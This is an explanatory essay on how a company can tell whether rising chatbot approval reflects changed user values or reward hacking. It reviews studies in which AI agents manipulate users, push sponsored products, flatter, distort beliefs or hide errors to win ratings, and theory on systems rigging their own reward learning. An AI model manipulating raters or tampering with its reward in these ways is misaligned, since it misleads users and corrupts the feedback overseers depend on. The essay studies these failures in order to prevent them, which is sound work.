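Many outputs have no verified answer, so researchers ask experts to review people's votes. On the website described in *SciArena* (2025), scientists vote on answers to questions about research literature. Three of the site's developers reviewed a random sample of 133 votes and judged 98 clearly reasonable, 23 defensible but ambiguous, and 12 incorrect. The reviewers could see each vote, which made the test easier to pass than if they had chosen between the answers themselves without seeing it.

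In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of chatbots that search the web, three experts agreed with users' votes 68 percent of the time on a sample of 100, excluding ties. Guessing would give 50 percent. The other 32 percent aren't necessarily mistakes. In the small three-day retest of chatbot answers, people agreed with their own earlier choices just as often. *Search Arena* treats the winning answer only as the one that suited the user better, not as the correct one.

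Experts and ordinary readers can also disagree because they like different things. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), people compared passages by human writers with passages from AI models that had received only instructions and examples. For quality, readers with Master of Fine Arts training preferred the human writing by nearly eight to one, while college-educated general readers preferred the AI writing by almost two to one. The trained readers also agreed with one another much more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.41 and the general readers scored 0.08.

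The trained readers may agree because they noticed faults that the others missed, or only because their courses taught them the same preferences. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) points out that researchers who average ratings of fiction implicitly assume there is one objective literary quality to measure. The paper instead describes each group's preferences as a set of weights on features of the text.

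Questions of taste have no right answers, so the company shouldn't treat experts' opinions as correct, but it can still learn from their objections. If an expert complains that every paragraph of a story ends on the same kind of image, the company can point this out to ordinary readers and let them choose again. Readers who change their choice had missed something they care about, while those who see the repetition and don't mind it have a different taste from the expert's.

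### Ratings given after the consequences

People often rate advice before they know whether it worked. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe such a rating as a forecast. If s is a possible outcome, U(s) is its value to the user, b(s) is how likely the user thinks it is, and P(s) is how likely it really is, then

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s), \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s)$$

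Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. The right set is worth 1 to them and the wrong one −1. A chatbot recommends a set that has only a 20 percent chance of being 8K, but convinces the customer that the chance is 90 percent. The foresight value, based on what the customer believes, is 0.8, while the hindsight value, based on the actual chance, is −0.6. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by sounding more certain, but that doesn't make the set any more likely to be 8K.

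Liang and colleagues tested this with 200 people in an invented online shop. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about three products. They then decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. One chatbot was trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

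| Training | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so a company that collected only those would have judged the two chatbots equally good. Participants' values can't have shifted in the few minutes between the two ratings, and the requirement was the same throughout. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 therefore measures approval that rested on false expectations. This experiment is a favourable case for the method, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. The training also used a language model instead of human raters, so the experiment doesn't show how large the fall would be for a chatbot trained on real users' votes.

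Ratings from real use show a similar pattern, with one exception. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier on more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a partner a message that Claude had written. Some wrote that they regretted it immediately. But approval stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief.

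The low ratings after regretted actions partly reflect how the cases were identified, since the classifier often relied on expressions of regret. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative. People can correct a rating in hindsight only if they find out what went wrong, and most of those who had adopted a false belief apparently hadn't learned that it was false.

Consequences can also mislead. Sound investment advice sometimes loses money, so the company should look at results across many users. And the results of career advice may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues address this by having a separate model predict what would happen, without showing it what the chatbot told the user. The prediction may be wrong, but the chatbot can't improve its rating by making the user more optimistic.

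### More time, tools and AI critiques

A quicker check is to help raters notice more in an output before they rate it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes an early attempt to have a model write critiques for human raters. The model's critiques were helpful more often than those of earlier models, but much less often than critiques written by people.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of help works for people judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Measured against verified labels, people working alone with web search were right 75.1 percent of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time. However, the fact-checker did worse than people on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest.

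For those 280 sentences, the researchers showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's work. Raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for raters without help. The quotations helped when the fact-checker's verdict was right and didn't make raters less accurate when it was wrong. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did very well when it was right, but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

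A company that shows raters an AI's verdict is therefore partly collecting that verdict a second time, so it is safer to show them evidence instead. For a large audit, the company could also divide the work as Jain and colleagues did, accepting the AI's verdict where its confidence is high and sending the rest to people who can consult quotations. This approach matched the verified labels 91.3 percent of the time.

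In a later round, raters from the same pool were right 82.7 percent of the time without help. By then, quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice. If the company's raters improved this much between 2025 and 2026, they would approve fewer wrong outputs, and the company could mistake their greater skill for a change in preferences.

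Giving raters extra time is easier to test than giving them tools. Wen and colleagues didn't vary their time limits, but the company could randomly give some raters three minutes per output and others fifteen, then compare how much more often each group approves right outputs than wrong ones.

### Telling raters what swayed them

Some influences are hard to notice even when raters take their time. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people who talked to manipulative AI agents came to favour harmful options more and the best options less. Yet they rated these agents about as sound and informative as neutral ones. A debriefing applies Colburn's test for covert influence by telling raters what influenced them and then asking them to judge again.

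In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose one to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. A random fifth of the books were secretly "sponsored". When the researchers told the chatbot to promote those books, 61.2 percent of people chose one, compared with 22.4 percent on the search page. Participants then decided whether to keep their book or take a dollar instead, and decided again after a debriefing in which they learned which books were sponsored.

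Before the debriefing, 30 to 39 percent kept their book, depending on the group. Afterwards, that share fell by about 5 points among people whose chatbot had tried to persuade them, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. Most people who had kept their book stood by it. That may be reasonable, because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so the books were probably no worse than the others. Raters who approved an answer with a hidden error might be less likely to stand by it after learning of the error.

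A problem with debriefing is that it may change people's choices even when it tells them little new. One group had received a warning in advance and had seen a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, but the share who kept their book still fell by 5.0 points after the debriefing. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people were reacting against the feeling of having been manipulated.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) found something similar. In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an AI agent with a harmful hidden aim. About half saw notices during the chat that pointed out the agent's manipulative tactics and possible motives. Everyone rated the advice, learned the agent's true aim, and rated the advice again. The table shows their ratings of its accuracy on a scale from 1 to 7.

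| Group | Before debriefing | After debriefing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notices during the chat | 4.91 | 3.93 | −0.98 |
| Notices during the chat | 3.76 | 3.15 | −0.61 |

The people with notices already knew much of what the debriefing told them, but their ratings still fell. If the debriefing's persuasive force alone caused their whole drop of 0.61, new information caused only about 0.4 of the other group's drop. The true figure is probably higher, because the debriefing confirmed an aim that the notices had only suggested. Participants also came to see AI assistants in general as less honest about their aims, though they had learned about only one rigged agent. A debriefing can therefore lower ratings of outputs that have nothing wrong with them.

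The company can allow for this by debriefing raters about the stored outputs as well as the current ones. In the invented example, the audit didn't explain why raters approved 68 percent of correct outputs in the stored set and 79 percent in the current set. Missed errors can't be the reason. If the current outputs are longer, raters may find the fuller explanations useful or mistake length for thoroughness.

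To find out, the company tells a random half of its raters that long answers tend to look more thorough than they are, marks the sentences that add nothing, and has these raters judge the correct outputs again. The other half judge the same outputs again after reading an unrelated message, which shows how much ratings change on a second look. If the debriefed raters still approve 79 percent of the current outputs, they stand by their judgment. If approval falls to 68 percent while the stored outputs keep their rating, the whole advantage depended on an impression that raters reject once they know about it.

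A result in between is more likely. Say approval among the informed raters falls from 79 to 74 percent for the current outputs and from 68 to 66 percent for the stored ones, and doesn't change among the other half of the raters. The 2-point fall for the stored outputs may reflect general suspicion. The current outputs' lead has shrunk from 11 points to 8, so informed raters stand by about three-quarters of it.

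The company should also report how many people changed their minds, because an average can hide differences between them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined posts by people who had noticed that ChatGPT flattered them. Some felt misled and began to doubt the work it had praised. Others still valued the encouragement, including one who mentioned working in mental wellness.

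### Comparing people by exposure

A debriefing can show whether raters endorse their new standard, but not whether it came from using chatbots. The simplest way to investigate the cause is to have heavy chatbot users and people who have never used one judge the same stored outputs. The results vary. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which collected over 1,200 evaluations of advice from people and chatbots, earlier use of language models made little difference to the ratings.

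Studies conflict on whether experience with AI helps people recognise its writing. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that frequent users identified it correctly 87.6 percent of the time. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), frequent AI users did no better than other people. This matters because raters who recognise AI writing may be judging where a text came from rather than how good it is.

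People who have never used AI are also hard to find, and made up only three (0.6 percent) of Smith and colleagues' participants. The share is surely higher in the general population, since that study recruited people online who were interested in chatting with AI. But anyone who still avoids chatbots in 2026 may do so because they dislike how chatbots write, so they may not resemble heavy users before they started. They also read AI-written emails and web pages, so they have had some exposure. The company would do better to compare light users with heavy ones, or to follow new users from their first week.

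Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. Its main weakness is the short length of the trials, which *Long-term Measurements* (2026) says typically last only weeks. The paper adds that records of ordinary use can cover longer periods but mix the chatbot's effect with everything else that happened. Shi and colleagues ran their trial for a month partly because a preference stated right after a conversation may reflect only the latest experience.

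The questions also have to match each time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a three-week trial in which people had 12 sessions with a chatbot. One question at the start was about AI chatbots in general, but the weekly questions were about the person's own chatbot, so the researchers couldn't use the first answer as a baseline for the later ones. The company can avoid this problem by asking people to rate the same stored outputs every time.

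A staggered release can stand in for an experiment when a company can't assign people to models. Suppose the company launches a new chatbot in region A in January and in region B in July. In June, users in both regions rate the stored outputs that they also rated the previous December. Approval has fallen from 70 to 60 percent in A, and from 70 to 65 percent in B. The estimated effect of the new chatbot is the difference between the two changes:

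$$(60 - 70) - (65 - 70) = -5$$

Something that affected both regions, such as news stories about flattering chatbots, caused the other 5 points of the fall in A. The method assumes that ratings in the two regions would have changed equally without the launch. The company can partly test this by checking whether they moved together in earlier months.

Change.org, a petition website, released an AI writing tool region by region. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared 279,131 petitions from the 65 weeks before the launch and the 11 weeks after it. The tool changed how people wrote petitions but didn't make the petitions more successful. The study didn't measure ratings, but the same design would work for them.

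When everyone gets a new model at once, the cause of a change is much harder to find. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common among the Claude conversations that users rated around June 2025, soon after two new models came out. They couldn't tell whether the new models had caused the increase, whether users had become more willing to share their troubles, or whether different people had started giving feedback.

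### Three questions in order

The company can now combine these methods. The order matters because the answer to each question affects how to read the next one.

1. **Did the raters change?** Current raters judge the stored outputs again. If their ratings match the old ones, the higher approval comes from something about the new outputs, and the company can go straight to the third question.
2. **Did the models cause the change?** The company compares ratings of the stored outputs between people whom it randomly assigned to different chatbots, or between regions that received a new chatbot at different times.
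3. **Do informed raters endorse the result?** The company audits facts first, then collects ratings after consequences or with better evidence, and finally debriefs raters about influences that remain. A few weeks later, it asks again, because a value shift has to last.

Neither answer to the second question settles the third. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.

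| Explanation | Stored outputs, rated again | Effect of using the model | Approval after corrections and debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outputs improved | No change | None | Holds, and the audit confirms the improvement |
| The model exploits raters | No change | None needed | Falls for wrong or padded outputs |
| Value shift | Ratings change | Possible but not required | Holds |
| Norm formed through use | Ratings change | Ratings change more with use, including among people who share a workplace | Holds if people endorse the norm, otherwise may fall |

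The invented company's case is mixed. The staggered release suggests that the new chatbot was part of the reason raters judged the stored outputs more harshly. Some of the current outputs' 12-point lead came from errors that raters missed, some from length that they mistook for thoroughness, and some from qualities that they still valued after the debriefing. The company can estimate the size of several parts of the change, but it would be wrong to call the whole change either a value shift or reward hacking.

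Other combinations are harder to separate. A norm may have begun as exploitation, for example if users first fell for praise and later came to expect it. Raters' judgments will then change as they use the chatbot, and after a debriefing some raters will disown the expectation while others keep it. The company can treat those two groups separately. If nearly everyone keeps it, the company faces the problem of Alice, who knows that her assistant made her comfortable with fast food and approves of the change. She would learn nothing new from another debriefing, so the company would need the judgment of people its chatbot hasn't influenced.

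## What training does when preferences move

The company has to choose which ratings to train its next chatbot on, and its January votes favour plainer answers than its December votes do. If it gives every vote equal weight, the chatbot will learn a mixture of two standards. Whether it should favour the newer votes depends on why the votes changed. The choice also has lasting effects, because the new chatbot can change the preferences the company measures next.

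### A decision problem in which the person changes

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. At each step, a system takes an action, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, in which the person doing the scoring can change too:

$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

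S contains the possible states of the world, and A contains the actions the system can take. Θ contains the person's possible "cognitive states", which include anything that affects their judgment, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ gives the scores the person would assign in cognitive state θ. T gives the probabilities of the next world state and cognitive state, both of which can depend on the system's action.

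A person in one cognitive state can also judge what happens to them in another, so the same events can have several totals. Take Bob again, who would want conspiracy theories only after exposure to them. At each step, the system either shows him some or does nothing. Before exposure, Bob gives a score of 10 to the system doing nothing and −100 to seeing the material. After exposure, he gives −100 to the system doing nothing and 100 to seeing the material. He returns to his original state whenever the system does nothing. Over three steps, the totals are as follows.

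| Whose preferences count | Always show | Never show | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 | Shows the material |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 30 | Shows the material |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 30 | Does nothing |

Two of the three objectives therefore reward the system for changing Bob's preferences. Using his final preferences gives the system the most freedom, because his original objections don't count.

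Training on Bob's initial preferences protects him only if the developer measures them before he sees the material. If the developer measures them afterwards, the system will keep showing him the material, even if he later loses interest. Collecting new ratings may not help, because Bob will ask for the same material again while his preferences are still affected by it. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

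Using initial preferences can also reward a system for changing someone. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial preferences will push him to become a poet and keep him at it while he is miserable.

Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to the objective based on final preferences, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. RLHF also resembles a short-sighted objective, since it usually scores one answer at a time. Shortening a system's horizon removes only some of its incentives to influence people. A system that looked only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, because the first exposure loses 100 points and the benefits come later. But it would still choose clickbait, because clickbait gains attention immediately and the user's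 trust is lost only later.

Other objectives forbid too much. One requires people's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system. Another, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows a course of action only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every cognitive state they could reach. Both allow only inaction in Bob's case, which seems right, but Diana's case has the same numbers. She is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, though she would be glad of the nudges once she had exercised. Both objectives would forbid those nudges. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each could either encourage undesirable influence or be too cautious to be useful.

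Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, criticise ParetoUD because inaction always passes its test, so it would often recommend doing nothing. They would let a system pursue a person's well-being within limits on how it may change them. For example, it could not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants and deeper values, or leave them with too many regrets. The proposal is a sketch, and developers would still have to work out how to measure things like conflict and regret. The limit on regret also relies on the person's final preferences. By itself, it wouldn't stop the assistant that made Alice comfortable with fast food, since she ends up with no regrets.

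### Incentives that a training method can reveal

A system can learn to change people even if nobody designs it to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a news recommender that earns reward for predicting clicks. It can learn to predict better, or make its users easier to predict by changing their interests or driving some of them away. Similarly, the company's chatbot could raise its approval by making users like warmth more or by losing the users who dislike warmth.

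A system can have an incentive without learning to act on it. To test when a system does learn to, Krueger and colleagues had a simple program play a game against its own past choices. In each round, it earned half a point more for defecting than for cooperating, but it also earned a full point if it had cooperated in the previous round. They trained it to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should have defected every time. With ordinary training, it almost always did.

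They then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. Copies that tended to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and the procedure kept them.

In a simulated news service, the same procedure improved the recommender's accuracy but also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The audience usually ended up with only one type of user. Krueger and colleagues built the users' tendency to change into the simulation, so it can't show how easily real readers change. It does show that the training procedure can affect how much a system changes its users, even if the measure of success stays the same.

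The company could introduce this kind of selection by accident. Suppose it gives ten versions of its chatbot to ten groups of users for a month, then keeps the version with the highest approval at the end. It will partly be selecting for versions that made their users more approving, even if it trained each version only on single answers. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the programs between environments so that none benefited from the changes it had caused. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple game but didn't work well in the news simulation.

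They also distinguish between removing an incentive to change people's preferences and adding an incentive to preserve them. They often favour the first, because people should still be able to change their minds after hearing a good argument.

### Learning that a system cannot rig

Another approach is to restrict how the system learns what people want. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can ask the mother and so choose the easier goal instead of learning which one to pursue. Even if the child loses a point for asking her, whichever goal results, asking her still yields 9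 points instead of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the system cannot change, on average, which reward function it will learn. In symbols, the sum

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid h]$$

must be the same for every way of acting, π. Here h is a full record of the system's actions and observations, and E[R | h] is the average reward function that the system would learn from that record. The same must hold from any point partway through.

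This condition still permits some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse its goal. Either way, there is an even chance its goal will be a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

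A stronger condition rules this out. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts the system can discover but not alter. For instance, if the child's parents are certain to agree, asking either of them reveals the answer but can't change it.

Armstrong and colleagues use a note in an envelope to illustrate how to meet this condition. A system can't influence its goal if we tell it to follow instructions someone wrote an hour ago. If we tell it to follow whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the note itself. But we could also tell it to follow the note someone would have written if we had never switched the system on. It could still write a note, but it would learn nothing from that about what the other note would have contained.

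The company's January ratings are like the note from an hour ago, and next month's votes are like the note the system can write itself. In an ordinary round of RLHF, a model can't alter ratings the company has already collected, but it can affect the ratings for the next round. The third kind of note corresponds to what users would have wanted without the chatbot, which the company could estimate from people it randomly assigned to go without the chatbot for some months.

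Training on those people's ratings ignores anything good that users learned from the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues raise the same problem with objectives based on how people would have changed on their own. Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, the system can almost certainly rig it. Developers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, which is difficult for a company that wants to keep learning from its users.

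### Giving recent comparisons more weight

If preferences have changed, a simpler response is to rely less on old data. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Their version, non-stationary DPO, minimizes

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \ln \sigma(h_i)$$

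For each pair i, h measures how much training has increased the model's tendency to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. The logistic function σ converts h into a probability. The comparison was made at time t, and the present time is T. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and the method approaches ordinary DPO as γ approaches 1.

With γ at 0.95, comparisons from the latest period count fully, those from 13 periods earlier count about half as much, and those from 50 periods earlier count 8 percent as much. If 100 periods each have the same number of comparisons, their total weight equals that of 20 periods counted fully.

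For a simplified class of models, Son and colleagues prove a limit on the error when

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{dT}}$$

where B is the most that preferences could have moved in total and d is the number of features that describe an answer. If B is four times as large, 1 − γ doubles and old comparisons lose weight faster. The proof assumes that the developer already knows B. Re-rating stored answers could give the company a rough idea of it.

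The main experiments used Llama 2 7B, an open language model. Son and colleagues measured how often the trained model favoured the same answer as the latest labels did. They created the changes in preference in three ways:

- **Blended surveys.** The labels began with US answers to questions about global issues and gradually moved towards those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO was right more than 60 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for ordinary methods.
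- **A sudden switch.** One reward model labelled the older comparisons and a different one labelled the newer ones. When most of the labels were reversed and the switch came late, the new method's advantage reached as much as 20 percentage points.
- **A gradual change.** The labels moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, and the new method's advantage was over 10 points.

When preferences did not change, the two methods did equally well. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference to ordinary DPO.

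These results show that the method can follow a change in labels, but nobody's preferences changed in the experiments. The researchers defined the latest labels as correct, so the experiments couldn't test whether following them was a good idea. The sudden switch also reversed far more preference labels than seem to have changed in the company's votes, so the company's gain would probably be smaller.

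### What happens if the company gets the cause wrong

Suppose the company has twelve months of comparisons between warm and plain answers, with the same number each month. Warm answers won 40 percent of the votes in the first six months and 60 percent in the last six. If every month counts equally, warm answers have a 50 percent share overall. If each month counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it, their share rises to 56 percent. The calculation is the same whatever caused the change.

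If users' values shifted for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, 60 percent is the right target, and weighting recent votes brings the company closer to it. But if newer warm answers win only because their errors are harder to notice, the right target is still 40 percent. Weighting recent votes would then more quickly teach the chatbot to hide errors, while giving less weight to the votes of people who had noticed them.

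If the preference is a norm formed through use, recent votes reflect what users now expect, but training on them can reinforce the chatbot's influence on those expectations. Suppose users' preferred level of warmth rises by half a point for every point that the chatbot gets warmer. A popular film about a friendly robot raises that level by 4 points, and the company adjusts its chatbot to match. Users then want 2 points more, then 1 more, and so on, until the total rise is 8 points, half of it caused by the company's adjustments. If users moved a full point for each point of warmth, their preferred level would keep rising with every adjustment.

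Keeping the January ratings avoids that loop, but it also means ignoring real changes in what people value. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to study this cost. In the model, people's values gradually adapt to changing circumstances. Each person has an AI assistant that estimates their values from the past and draws them back towards that estimate. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, the person's values lag behind by

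$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$$

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast it updates its estimate, and w is how fast the person adapts. Without the assistant, the lag is v/w.

With the researchers' default values of 0.1 for α and λ and 0.05 for w, the lag is 40v, twice what it would be without an assistant. If the assistant updates ten times more slowly, the lag is 220v. In the model, sycophancy makes the lag worse because it hides how outdated the estimate is, so people keep relying on the assistant.

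In this model, faster updating always reduces the lag, because the assistant only pulls people towards values they used to hold. The model doesn't include a chatbot that pulls people towards whatever earns it approval, the case where fast updating does the most harm. The model therefore gives a good reason not to freeze a standard indefinitely, but it doesn't show that the company should trust its newest ratings.

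Old ratings only partly protect against exploitation. They contain few examples of tricks the chatbot learned later, so a reward model trained on them may score those tricks highly. January's raters may also have had weaknesses that nobody has noticed yet.

Freezing the January standard also has a cost if warmth has become a norm, because users who expect a friendly greeting may leave.

### Keeping a fixed and a current measure

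A developer can argue that training can accommodate both old and new standards. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes "continual alignment" as training on current preferences with a penalty for moving too far from behaviour that developers approved earlier. *LifeAlign* (2025) proposes a method that learns new preferences while keeping a condensed memory of old ones.

These approaches help when a model forgets good behaviour as it learns something new, but a developer can't use a general penalty for change to decide which old behaviour to keep. If the company gave January's 40 percent and December's 60 percent equal weight, it would aim for 50 percent, which is too low if values shifted and too high if the errors in the new answers are hidden.

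The company would learn more by scoring each new version separately on current ratings and on a fixed set of questions with verified answers. If the two scores conflict, an audit and a debriefing can help it decide which of the new ratings to train on.

The company can also discount old data selectively. A judgment that an answer contained a false statement about photosynthesis is as good in December as it was in January, so there is no reason to give it less weight. But the company can discount old judgments about tone once informed users have endorsed a new preference. To do this, it has to record why people preferred an answer, or ask about accuracy and tone separately.

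Goodhart's law applies to the fixed measure too. If the company keeps choosing whichever version scores best on the same verified questions, it will gradually optimize for those questions, so it should keep some of them out of training and add new ones regularly.
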